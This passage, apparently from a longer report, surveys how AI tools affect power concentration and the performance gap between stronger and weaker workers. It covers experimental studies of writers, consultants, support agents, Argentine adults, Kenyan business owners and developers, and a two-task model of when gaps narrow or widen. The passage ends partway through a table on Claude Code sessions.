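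Meta promises agents that pursue the user's goals, with a private mode that even Meta cannot read, but it would still set the limits on what the agents may do. Its board would approve the safety rules, but Zuckerberg controls the company as its founder. Meta's planned auction of extra computing power would also favour people with money. In an eviction case, the landlord might be able to buy a thousand hours of an agent's best legal work and the tenant only one.

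### Wide distribution as a check on power

Supporters can reply that these are arguments for distributing AI more widely. Zuckerberg's own example is a market in which one business has superintelligence and crushes its rivals, which no business could do if they all had it. Some of Meta's critics agree. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, called open-source AI vital for preventing a future in which "oligarchs control everything", but it does not want everyone to depend on Meta's systems, even open-source ones. Drago and Laine make getting AI to ordinary people one of their three main remedies, provided that it serves its users and gives them control in the AI economy.

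Wide access to AI could also give workers back some bargaining power. Suppose an AI system can do a designer's $60,000 job for $20,000. Her employer then has little reason to pay her more than $20,000 for it. But if AI agents let her run a studio that earns her $70,000, she can leave and be better off. Other designers have agents too, however, and if thousands of them open studios, prices will fall. She will then keep her income only if she has something the others lack, such as a reputation or her own computing hardware. Her bargaining power, like the value of her skill, would depend on having something scarce to offer.

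Zuckerberg disagrees most sharply with Kulveit and colleagues about competition. He thinks it protects people, while they think it pushes people aside. If a thousand trading firms had identical AI systems, none could dominate. But a firm that waited for a human to approve each trade would lose to those that didn't, so all of them would stop waiting. People would then make fewer of the decisions, even though AI was widely distributed.

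Ball rejects both concentrated power and the most extreme decentralisation, because he does not want any company to control the economy or any individual to be able to harm millions of people easily. He wants people to have control over their AI tools as well as access to them, and he wants some collective limits on the most dangerous uses. He does not yet say which institutions could maintain that balance once governments no longer depend on people's work.

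## Experiments in which weaker performers gained most

Much of the hopeful case rests on the claim that AI tools help weaker performers most. Five studies between 2023 and 2026 found this pattern. Some identified weaker performers by the quality of their work, others by experience or schooling. Experiments cannot test the larger question of whether governments will one day stop needing their citizens.

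### Early results in writing and consulting

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own line of work. (The number was 444 in a draft from March of that year, and some later papers repeat that figure.) The participants, who included marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, wrote texts such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Each task was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, and participants received a base payment of $10 plus up to $14 for good work.

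Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half of the writers signed up for ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and could use it for the second task. The rest signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations graded every piece from 1 to 7 without knowing which writers had ChatGPT.

Without ChatGPT, the second task took 27 minutes on average. Access to ChatGPT cut that by 11 minutes and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on the second and finished about ten minutes sooner. Those with high grades on the first task saved as much time, but their grades did not change.

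Luck alone would produce some catching up here. The graders often disagreed about the same piece, so a writer with a bad first grade had probably been unlucky and would tend to do better next time, even without AI. The group without ChatGPT shows how large this effect is. In that group, the correlation between first and second grades was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With ChatGPT it was only 0.14, so how well people wrote alone was a poor guide to how well they would do with the tool.

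One reason is that many of them did little of the writing themselves. In the group with access, 33 per cent told Noy and Zhang that they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53 per cent said they had edited it, but on average they spent only 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in a large block of text. Their work earned no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output that the graders also marked. People of different abilities get similar grades when they hand in much the same text.

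In the March draft, Noy and Zhang also tested whether ChatGPT especially helps people who have good ideas but struggle to put them on paper, and found no clear sign that it does. Participants whose writing was weak compared with their other skills did not gain noticeably more than others.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. The frontier separates tasks that AI does well from tasks it does badly, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. On tasks that AI does well, according to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work whose quality was over 40 per cent higher. Performance rose by about 43 per cent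 for the half who had started lower and 17 per cent for the rest.

The difference between the two halves probably narrowed along with the ratio. By the same arithmetic as with Ana and Ben, it narrowed if the lower half began at more than about two-fifths of the upper half's level, and consultants who all passed the same firm's hiring process are unlikely to be further apart than that.

### How a support tool passes on the best agents' knowledge

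The writers and consultants in these experiments did assignments the researchers had set, but two other studies followed people in their ordinary jobs. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. Developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks on average, and less experienced developers gained more than that. The number of tasks completed doesn't measure their size or quality.

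*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the customer-support study mentioned earlier, followed 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, an older model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because managers might have started with teams that were about to improve anyway. But the agents dealt with real customers, and the company recorded how many problems they solved.

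Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, reports a 35 per cent gain for less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Stanford HAI's article *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work?* (2023) offers an explanation for the results at both ends of the skill range. The developers trained the assistant on data from over 5,000 of the company's own agents, including its best ones. It follows the chat between agent and customer and suggests replies, which the agent may use or ignore. When a newcomer meets an unfamiliar fault, the assistant suggests something close to a top agent's answer while the customer waits. Without it, the newcomer would have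 to ask a colleague, search the manual or guess. A top agent learns nothing from the same suggestion because it reflects what top agents already do.

If the tool passes on the habits of experienced agents, it may help newcomers learn the job faster. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. Newcomers could also have improved for simpler reasons, such as better English, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find that the tool made agents more fluent. But their analysis of the wording of conversations, described in the NBER digest, supports the idea that newer agents were picking up those habits.

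In the writing experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT could write a press release but had no information about the participants' employers. When Noy and Zhang contacted participants two weeks later, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers and products. The support assistant was useful because it supplied such information, but it depended on having experts to learn from. When the company changes its software, someone has to work out the new fixes before any assistant can pass them on.

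### Argentine adults with and without further education

Employers had already selected most of the people in these four studies for the work they did. A consulting firm chose to hire even the "lower half" of its staff. Evidence that AI narrows the performance gap between colleagues therefore cannot show whether it would narrow the gap between outsiders and the people who get hired.

To address this, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults for their experiment through survey companies instead of an employer. The participants were aged 25 to 45 and took part in late 2025. The 520 less educated participants had finished secondary school but had either not started a degree or similar course or completed less than half of one. The 654 more educated participants had completed more than half, and most had graduated. Participants could earn up to about $18 in supermarket vouchers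 for good answers.

Participants received one of three versions of the same kind of problem. In one, they work for a burger delivery business with two branches, North and South, and their boss wants to know why customers are complaining about slow deliveries from North. The attached report shows that couriers take about the same time at both branches, 15 minutes in the North and 13 in the South, but the North kitchen takes 29 minutes to prepare an order while the South kitchen takes 18. A staff table suggests the likely cause is inexperience, since North's two grill cooks have been there for an average of two weeks, compared with four months for South's. A good reply would identify this cause and propose a practical remedy, such as training.

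The GPT-4.1 assistant had the report but not the boss's email, so participants had to tell it what the boss was asking. The diagnosis and proposed solution counted for two-thirds of the score, and writing quality for the rest. The table gives averages for everyone in each group, whether or not they used the assistant. An overall score of 0 is the average for less educated participants without AI. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

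| | Less educated, without AI → with AI | More educated, without AI → with AI | Gap, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (SD) | 0 → 1.242 | 0.548 → 1.382 | 0.548 → 0.139 |
| Found the root cause | 49.5% → 84.1% | 64.7% → 88.1% | 15.2 → 4.0 points |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 → 9.7 | 10.4 → 8.9 | 0.3 → 0.8 |
| Later questions, without AI (SD) | 0 → 0.171 | 0.300 → 0.371 | 0.300 → 0.200 |

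The finding that the assistant closed three-quarters of the gap in overall scores comes from dividing the reduction by the original gap:

(0.548 − 0.139) ÷ 0.548 = 0.409 ÷ 0.548 ≈ 0.75

Allowing for chance, the remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.31 SD, so the assistant may have closed anywhere from somewhat less than half of the gap to all of it. It is much more certain that the assistant narrowed the gap. Less educated people with the assistant also comfortably outscored more educated people without it, so on this task having AI mattered more than having been to university.

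The less educated did not catch up on speed, however. They saved about a minute and the more educated saved a minute and a half, although that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

An AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers, and it may have favoured text written by another AI. To check this, Cruces and colleagues had two economics students grade 117 answers without knowing who had used the assistant. The students' average grades correlated at 0.95 with the model's. When models from Anthropic and Google did the grading, the size of each group's gain changed a little, but the gap between the groups narrowed by almost the same amount.

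The education gap without AI depends on the task as well as the people. Cruces and colleagues piloted their problems to make sure that less educated people would find them difficult but possible. They contrast their experiment with a British one by Haslberger and colleagues, in which people with more education did no better than those with less when working without AI, so the tool had no education gap to close. The 0.548 SD gap is for this problem, and other kinds of work could have a larger gap or none.

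### How participants used the assistant

Cruces and colleagues kept the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant. The two education groups relied on it about equally. People in each group sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task. Roughly two-thirds directly told the assistant to draft the reply.

More educated users managed the conversation somewhat better. They gave more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem, and 22 per cent of them developed their request over several messages, compared with 14 per cent of less educated users. They were also less likely to submit an answer pasted entirely from the assistant (60 per cent did, compared with 70 per cent of less educated users) and more likely to mix its text with their own.

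Cruces and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that the more educated may have stayed ahead partly because they added something of their own. Answers pasted in full scored about 0.1 SD higher on average than answers that combined AI text with the user's own. The amount of help people requested predicted their scores much better than whether they added their own text. Someone who asked the assistant about only one of the boss's questions missed the points available for the others, however well they rewrote the reply.

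Participants chose how to use the tool, so none of these comparisons is an experiment. People who cover every part of a problem with an assistant might do the same without one.

### Minutes later, without AI

After submitting their replies, all participants lost access to the assistant. The next question came immediately but was set a week later in the story. The boss, who has been ill and hasn't read the email, asks for a quick explanation on the way into a meeting. Participants then answered two multiple-choice questions, one about the chart in the report and one about another detail.

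On average, having used AI did not leave people helpless at this point. Among less educated participants, those who had been offered the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than those who hadn't. Among more educated participants, the difference was 0.071 SD, which could easily be chance. All of the improvement came from the question about the cause, and neither group did any better on the multiple-choice questions.

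The improvement is small compared with the assistant's immediate effect. The assistant had raised the share of less educated participants who identified the root cause from about 50 to 84 per cent, equivalent to roughly 0.7 SD. When the boss asked for the cause minutes later, their advantage was only 0.24 SD, so some of them evidently couldn't repeat the diagnosis they had sent.

The gap between the education groups also largely returned. It was 0.300 SD among people who had worked without AI and 0.200 SD among those offered it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant clearly made the groups' answers more alike, but there is no clear evidence that it made their understanding more alike.

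Time spent on the task seems to matter. Cruces and colleagues took the participants who had asked the assistant for more help than most and split them by whether they had spent more or less time on the task than the typical participant with access. The fast and slow groups submitted equally good replies. On the questions that followed, the slow group scored 0.73 SD above the less educated people who had never had AI, and the fast group only 0.07 SD above. Participants who had worked slowly but asked for little help scored 0.49 SD above the same comparison group.

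This suggests that people can get a lot of help and still understand the answer if they take the time to work through it. But the experiment didn't assign anyone to work slowly, and conscientious people may both spend longer on any task and remember more of it. The results hold when Cruces and colleagues control for education, age, gender and work experience, but these are poor proxies for conscientiousness.

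The questions also do not test whether anyone became better at analysing business problems. They concern the problem participants had just finished, and a person could answer the main question by remembering a sentence from the chat. Cruces and colleagues therefore write of gains that "carry over" and avoid calling them learning. Testing whether people had acquired a skill would require a new problem and a longer wait, as in some of the learning experiments described in a later section.

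### How far the results reach

A test with a maximum score can hide differences between participants. If AI lifts one person from 4 to 10 out of 10 and another from 8 to 10, their scores are equal even if the second could have earned a 13 without the limit. Among participants in Argentina with access to AI, about 21 per cent of the more educated and 13 per cent of the less educated scored 9.75 or more. The limit therefore hid some of the difference between the best answers, but most participants scored below it.

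Cruces and colleagues also have better evidence on this point. They hired an independent researcher to regrade the answers by a method with no maximum score. A model ranked the answers in groups of ten, and the researcher turned the rankings into ratings like those used in chess. The gap still narrowed. But no grading method can remove the limit set by the problem itself. After blaming the new cooks and proposing a sensible way to train them, even a brilliant analyst has little left to add. Running the restaurant would offer many more chances to outperform a competent colleague.

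In the writing experiment, the quality of ChatGPT's own writing limited how good the work got. The average grade with ChatGPT was about 4.5 out of 7, so graders had plenty of room to reward better work, but participants rarely produced it because most handed in roughly what ChatGPT had written. The gap between weaker and stronger performers narrowed, as it did among support agents, but the implications for workers are different. A new support agent who handles a customer with an expert's advice is doing the job better. Someone who pastes in a finished press release also gets a better result, but an employer could reasonably ask why it needs that person.

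The short tasks also suited the tools. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that theirs called for clear, fairly generic writing, which was ChatGPT's main strength, and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Participants could give ChatGPT the whole assignment in a short message, whereas in many jobs much of the work is deciding what the assignment should be. Noy and Zhang therefore expected smaller direct gains in real jobs. Still, two months later, 42 per cent of participants who had been offered ChatGPT in the experiment had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 per cent of the others. Those figures can't show whether the weaker writers still benefited most.

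The support study is the best answer to the complaint about artificial tasks, but the job it covers consists of many short, similar text conversations, so an assistant can learn what works from thousands of earlier cases. A manager deciding whether to close a branch has few earlier cases to draw on and may wait years to find out whether the decision was right.

Cruces and colleagues recruited people through survey companies rather than from within firms, but their sample was not a cross-section of Argentina either. Everyone had finished secondary school and had access to a computer. The survey companies invited more than 74,000 people to reach the final 1,174, and about a third of those who qualified dropped out before the end. Dropout rates were similar in the groups with and without AI, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But the people who might struggle most with a chatbot,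 such as those who left school early or rarely use a computer, were largely absent. Outside the experiment, more educated people are also more likely to use AI at all.

All the models these studies identify are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. When people mostly hand in the AI's work, a better model should raise everyone to the same higher standard, including the strong writers whose grades didn't improve with GPT-3.5. But a better model can widen the difference in output when an important part of the job still depends on the person, as in the two-task example based on Benzell and Myers's model. Cruces and colleagues accept that more capable AI could weaken or reverse the pattern they found, and in some other studies skilled users have already gained more than less skilled ones.

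## Why skilled users sometimes gain more

*The Economist* argued in a 2025 article, "How AI will divide the best from the rest", that although early studies had suggested weaker performers could benefit from AI, newer studies of more complex tasks found that strong performers gained far more. Benzell and Myers, who quote the article, list ten studies of generative AI in particular jobs. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers, in jobs from ad copywriting to taxi driving. The other three, on small-business owners, student debaters and investment analysts, found that AI widened it.

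Imas also finds that AI more often narrows the gap between skilled and less skilled users. But the exceptions matter to the hopeful case, because Zuckerberg expects AI to help people build things of their own, and running a small business is closer to that than answering support chats.

### Advice that users have to judge

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied business owners in Kenya. The 640 owners ran businesses ranging from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches. The researchers randomly gave some owners access to an AI mentor built on GPT-4, which they could ask for advice over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. The experiment lasted five months, and the researchers measured revenue and profit.

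On average, the mentor had no clear effect on either. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did just over 15 per cent better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. With changes of that size, a strong shop taking $200 a week would take $230, and a weak one taking $100 would take $92. The difference between them would grow from $100 to $138, and the ratio from 2 to 2.5.

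Both percentages are rough, because each comes from only part of a modest sample. They also compare the AI mentor with the printed guide, so some of the 8 per cent by which weak performers did worse with the mentor could reflect a useful guide instead of harmful AI advice.

Imas, citing a 2023 version of the study, writes that the same mentor helped some owners and not others because weak performers brought it harder, more open-ended problems, on which its advice was less useful. In a later abstract, Otis and colleagues instead write that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

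A made-up example shows how much that choice can matter. A café owner sells 100 cups of coffee a day for $1 each. Each cup costs her 60 cents to make, so she earns $40. She asks the mentor how to attract more customers, and it suggests cutting the price to 80 cents, opening earlier or delivering to nearby offices. At the lower price she would earn only 20 cents a cup and have to sell 200 cups to make the same $40. An owner who knows that her regulars won't drink twice as much coffee would skip the price cut and try the offices, while one who doesn't know this may take the first suggestion and earn less.

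The assistant in the customer-support study could draw on thousands of similar cases. The café owner's AI mentor has only the information she gives it about her business, and she may need weeks to find out whether its advice worked.

The result of the debating experiment is harder to explain by what people chose to ask, because Roldán-Monés (2026), in *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, gave students the same kind of task and assigned the tool at random. The experiment ran for three days at two Spanish universities with 142 undergraduates in law, economics or business, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?* Under his registered plan, *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates* (2023), about half the students would get a short training session and use ChatGPT through three rounds of one-to-one debates, while the rest would have only ordinary internet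 access. He asked whether ChatGPT would reduce inequality in debating skill, but the 2024 version of the paper reported that high-ability students gained significantly more.

Unlike the writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment, a debater has to defend ChatGPT's text against an opponent. Suppose ChatGPT supplies the argument that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and the opponent cites a rent-controlled city where supply grew. A student who understands the argument can point out what else changed in that city, while one who has only memorised it has no reply. Weaker students may therefore have got less out of equally good notes.

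Benzell and Myers's third exception is Kim and colleagues' randomised experiment on investment decisions. Investors, like the café owner, have to decide which analysis to act on, and they may not learn for months whether they were right.

These cases fit *The Economist*'s thesis only loosely. The consultants' assignments could also be called "complex", yet the weaker half of the consultants gained more. A better description of what the Kenyan owners and the debaters had in common is that their results depended on what they did with the AI's output.

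### Skill with the tool itself

If using AI well is a separate skill, the people who have it may not be the ones who were already ahead. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Bharat Anand and Lihi Idan tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students had three days to teach themselves how large language models work, and had to study for at least three hours a day. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, articles and fellow students, but no language model. Everyone then took a multiple-choice exam and could bring one page of notes.

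The ChatGPT group scored 56 per cent on average, and the group without it scored 48 per cent. Twenty students in the second group dropped out before the exam, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group, so the remaining students in the two groups may have differed in motivation as well as in study materials.

Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit from ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT didn't widen the gap between strong and weak students. Anand and Idan describe the result as compressing the old inequalities, but the gap stays the same if both groups gain equally.

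Students gained more from ChatGPT when they had more of what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to ask a model precise questions, check its answers and refine the request. Beginners had the most to learn, and with this skill they gained more than advanced students did. Without it, they gained much less. A preference for studying with language models was a poor predictor of this competence, with a correlation of only 0.26.

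The measurement of that skill is a weak point. Anand and Idan say that students rated their own skill before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour. If students rated themselves, the ratings may partly reflect confidence or general experience with computers.

They also tried three ways of helping beginners who studied with ChatGPT. The table compares two of these methods with giving no extra help.

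| Beginners with ChatGPT | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 38% | 22 points |
| A fourth hour of study a day | 37% | 22 points |
| A map of the topics and the order to study them in | 45% | 14 points |

The extra hour made no difference. The map raised the average score by seven points, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. It had a larger effect on the spread of scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students without a map would have scored between 16 and 60 per cent, and about two-thirds of those with one between 31 and 59. The bottom of that range rose by 15 points, while the top hardly moved. The map also seemed to help students with the least AI skill most, which makes sense because someone who doesn't know what to ask can work down a list of topics.

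A shopkeeper asking for business advice has no such list. Imas makes a similar distinction in the wider research. Studies that give people a defined task, a tool and some training tend to find narrower gaps, while studies that let people decide when and how to use AI often find that those already ahead gain more. The debating experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since the students had an assigned task and some training. Guidance on how to use a chatbot may not be enough when people must then perform without the chatbot.

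### Experience in software and economics

Studies of software developers disagree about whether experienced or inexperienced developers gain more from AI. In the three field experiments described earlier, less experienced developers gained more from a coding assistant. But Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers, by Daniotti and colleagues, that found the gains concentrated among experienced developers and little evidence that early-career developers benefited at all. Imas reports that Google's internal evaluation also found larger effects for experienced developers. In Chen and Stratton's study of about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

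Part of the disagreement may arise because different tools leave different work to the developer. An assistant that completes the next few lines saves a beginner from looking up a command, but one that writes a whole feature leaves the developer to decide whether the code is right and fits the rest of the program. Imas cites work by Beane and colleagues that identifies three abilities behind effective use of AI in coding: reading code quickly, knowing when to distrust it, and judging how the pieces fit together. Developers acquire these abilities over years of practice, so on this account AI made code easier to write but left beginners with the part of the job they were worst at.

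The studies also differ in method. The field experiments assigned access to the assistant, while data on everyday work include people who chose their own tools and projects. Experienced developers may choose projects where AI is more useful, or work for firms that make better use of it.

AI seems to have narrowed one gap among academic economists and widened another. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) reports on *Equalizing or Polarizing?*, a paper by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang. They combined publication records, measures of AI-assisted writing drawn from the text of papers, and a survey of 227 economists. They found only weak evidence that AI raised the average number of working papers. But with greater exposure to AI, economists without research assistants came closer to matching the output of those who had them, while senior economists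 pulled further ahead of junior ones.

Junior economists already used AI more and were more likely to use agents, so a lack of access or willingness can't explain why they fell behind. Jiang and Wang argue that AI makes accumulated expertise more valuable by taking over execution, such as cleaning data and writing code. Once anyone can run an analysis in an afternoon, knowing which analysis is worth running matters more. A senior economist without an assistant benefits from both the help with execution and the higher value of expertise.

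Other research is more mixed. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) found larger gains in published papers among early-career researchers in the social and behavioural sciences. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, found that economists named about 0.55 more human assistants on papers that disclosed AI use than on their other papers, a difference equal to two-thirds of the average for papers without a disclosure. Fourie suggests that researchers who save time with AI take on larger projects, for which they want more help, though they might also just use both AI and assistants on more ambitious projects. If Fourie is right, AI could help an economist with no assistant catch up on a given study while those with assistants move on to bigger ones.

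None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to use AI. But in Jiang and Wang's model, the gap between more and less skilled users can first narrow and then widen as AI gets better at conceptual work, and a single experiment would miss that pattern.

### A model with two tasks

Benzell and Myers's model, used briefly at the start, produces the same reversal with very little machinery. It follows two workers whose job consists of two tasks:

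output = √(skill on task 1 × skill on task 2)

When the skills a job requires multiply each other's value, weakness in one task lowers the quality of the final work. A financial analyst who builds excellent models from badly prepared data produces poor forecasts. For the same reason, better data are worth more to an analyst who builds better models.

When an AI tool arrives, each worker uses it only for tasks it does better than they do. For those tasks, the tool's skill level replaces the worker's in the formula.

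Suppose task 1 is preparing data and task 2 is interpreting it. The stronger analyst, H, has skills of 4 and 8, and the weaker one, L, has skills of 1 and 2. Without AI, H produces √(4 × 8) = 5.66 and L produces √(1 × 2) = 1.41. The table shows what happens as AI improves at preparing data.

| AI's level on task 1 | H's output | L's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
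| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Until the AI reaches level 4, only L has a use for it, so every improvement brings L closer to H. Above level 4, both use it, and each improvement raises their outputs by the same percentage. H's output rises by more because it is larger to begin with. At level 9 the gap between their outputs is the same as it was without AI, and at level 16 it is a third larger.

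At level 16, L is no worse off and now produces exactly what H could produce unaided. As with Ana and Ben, whether inequality has grown depends on the measure, because the difference between L and H has grown while the ratio has halved. Benzell and Myers use the difference, as many experiments do, so their warnings about rising inequality refer to a growing difference.

Experiments are most likely to mislead when the AI is between levels 4 and 9. At level 5, H produces 6.32 and L produces 3.16, so a trial comparing workers with and without AI would show the gap falling from 4.24 to 3.16. Researchers would correctly conclude that the tool narrows the gap, but at that point every further improvement in the tool widens it. To see this, they would have to compare an older version of the AI with a newer one, and most trials compare one version with no AI.

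Today's narrowing is thus not evidence that the gap will keep shrinking. Whether the strongest workers benefit is one clue to where the gap is heading. In the customer-support study, the best agents gained almost nothing, which suggests that the assistant was not yet better than they were at the tasks it could help with. In the consulting and Argentine experiments, the stronger group also gained, though less than the weaker group. In the model, this suggests that the gap may already have passed its narrowest point.

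The wider gap may not last either. If AI also learns to interpret data, L narrows the gap on the second task too. With AI at level 4 on both tasks, L produces 4 and H produces 5.66, because H still does the interpreting. The difference of 1.66 is much smaller than when AI could only prepare data. Benzell and Myers find that gaps close fastest when AI improves evenly across tasks. If AI does only one part of a job well, people still compete on the rest.

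### When the stronger worker has a weak spot

In the example so far, H is better at both tasks, but in many workplaces the most productive person is bad at something. Imagine an engineer whose designs are excellent but whose reports are hard to follow, with a skill of 4 in design and 1 in writing. A colleague has a skill of 1 in design and 2 in writing. The engineer produces √(4 × 1) = 2 and the colleague √(1 × 2) ≈ 1.41, a difference of about 0.59.

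Now they both get an AI that writes at level 2. The colleague already writes that well and gains nothing. The engineer's output rises to √(4 × 2) = 2.83. The difference between their outputs grows to 1.41, and this time the ratio grows too, from 1.41 to 2. The AI isn't especially good at anything, but it widened the gap because it made up for the stronger worker's weak writing.

The result reverses if the same skill levels are rearranged so that one engineer is better at both tasks. Suppose one engineer designs at level 4 and writes at level 2, while the other does both at level 1. Without AI they produce 2.83 and 1, a difference of 1.83. The same writing tool now helps only the weaker engineer, whose output rises to 1.41, and the difference narrows to 1.41.

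Benzell and Myers answer *The Economist* by arguing that who gains depends on whether people who are good at one part of the job tend to be good at the others, and on how the AI compares with each worker on each part. In their view, neither the complexity of the task nor the skill of the workers settles the question.

AI can also reverse who produces more without changing the size of the gap. If the first pair of engineers had an AI that designs instead of one that writes, then at a design level of about 3.3 the colleague would produce 2.59 and the engineer would still produce 2. The difference is 0.59 again, but the colleague is now ahead. Researchers who measured only the spread of output would find no change.

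Benzell and Myers also looked at whether people who are strong in one skill tend to be strong in another. Among 1,618 Americans, scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a university entrance test, had a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was weaker in some fields, such as legal services, but they found no industry or occupation where it was negative. Earlier estimates of the correlation between social and manual skills range from −0.4 to −0.6, so people who are good with others tend to be worse with their hands.

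Most AI tools so far have helped with mental work, where people who are good at one task are usually good at others. If the tools are also better than the weakest workers but not the best, the model predicts that the gaps between workers will narrow, which is what most experiments have found.

Hiring can also mean that a firm's employees who are better at one skill tend to be worse at another, even if the two skills go together in the population. A firm that wants people of a certain overall standard will accept a brilliant designer who writes badly and a fine writer who designs less well, but it will turn away someone weak at both and may lose someone strong at both to a better employer. Benzell and Myers show this with an extreme case in which firms sort workers perfectly by output. Real hiring is much less exact, but this selection is another reason why an experiment among colleagues might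 show a different effect from one among the general public.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

Nobody in the model can lose by having AI, because workers use it only when it is better than they are. The Kenyan owners show that people can misjudge when that is. Suppose L, the analyst with skills of 1 and 2, hands the interpretation to an AI that is only at level 1 but sounds very confident. L's output falls from 1.41 to 1. If H recognizes that the AI's interpretation is poor and ignores it, the gap between their outputs grows from 4.24 to 4.66, even though the AI has helped neither of them. Benzell and Myers point out that the consulting experiment also found cases in which people did worse with AI than without it.

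Misplaced trust in AI is likely to hurt weaker performers more, since recognising a bad answer often takes the same knowledge as producing a good one. Better AI would reduce the damage by giving fewer bad answers, but people might also check it less often and miss more of the mistakes that remain.

In the model, everyone also gets the same benefit from the same tool, though Anand and Idan's results suggest otherwise. Suppose two analysts each have one skill at level 1 and another at level 2, but one gets level-4 work out of the AI while the other, who asks vaguer questions, gets level 2. They produced the same amount before, and now one produces 2.83 and the other 2. Such differences would offset weaker workers' other disadvantages if those workers were better at using AI, and add to them if they were worse.

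The model also keeps jobs fixed. The engineer and the colleague each design and write, but their employer could have the engineer do both sets of designs and the colleague write both reports. If each task takes the same time, every finished job would then combine design skill of 4 with writing skill of 2, and the pair would produce 5.66 in total, compared with 4.24 when they work separately with the AI. The writing tool would then add nothing, because the colleague already writes as well as it does. An experiment that left their jobs unchanged would measure the gain from the AI but not the larger gain available from dividing the work this way.

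Finally, the model includes only tasks that AI could in principle do. If the AI reached level 16 on both tasks, H and L would each produce 16 and the gap would be zero. Benzell and Myers warn against reading this as a forecast of equality, because they assume that people don't differ in anything AI can't do. If the analysts also had to win clients' trust, which only people could do, any remaining gap would come from how well each did it.

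If the AI did everything, the employer might also decide it needed neither worker. Lichtinger observes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments that give workers a tool can't capture this decision.

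## Doing work that used to need a specialist

Most of the experiments so far measured how much AI improved people's performance at work they could already do, at least badly. Workers also say AI lets them do new kinds of work. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), 75 per cent of users reported completing tasks they previously couldn't perform. The survey covered 9,000 workers at nearly 100 businesses, according to the news site DIGIT, and the new tasks ranged from automating spreadsheets to reviewing code. But OpenAI sells the tools it was asking about, and someone who has never reviewed code may not know whether they have done it well.

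### Programming without being a programmer

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A user describes what they want, and the agent reads files, writes code, runs it and tries to fix what fails. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model, not a researcher, read each transcript and judged who the user was, how much they knew and whether they succeeded.

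The model inferred occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary, and legal or clinical documents in the project. It had instructions not to treat coding as a sign that someone codes for a living, so a lawyer who wrote a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a lawyer. It could infer an occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions.

The model rated expertise on a five-point scale by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she states exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong.

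"Verified success" meant that the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as a passed test, a saved change to the code or the user's confirmation.

| | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software workers, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other workers, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all sessions with a clear goal | 15% | 77% |
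| Intermediate users and above, all sessions with a clear goal | 28–33% | 91–92% |

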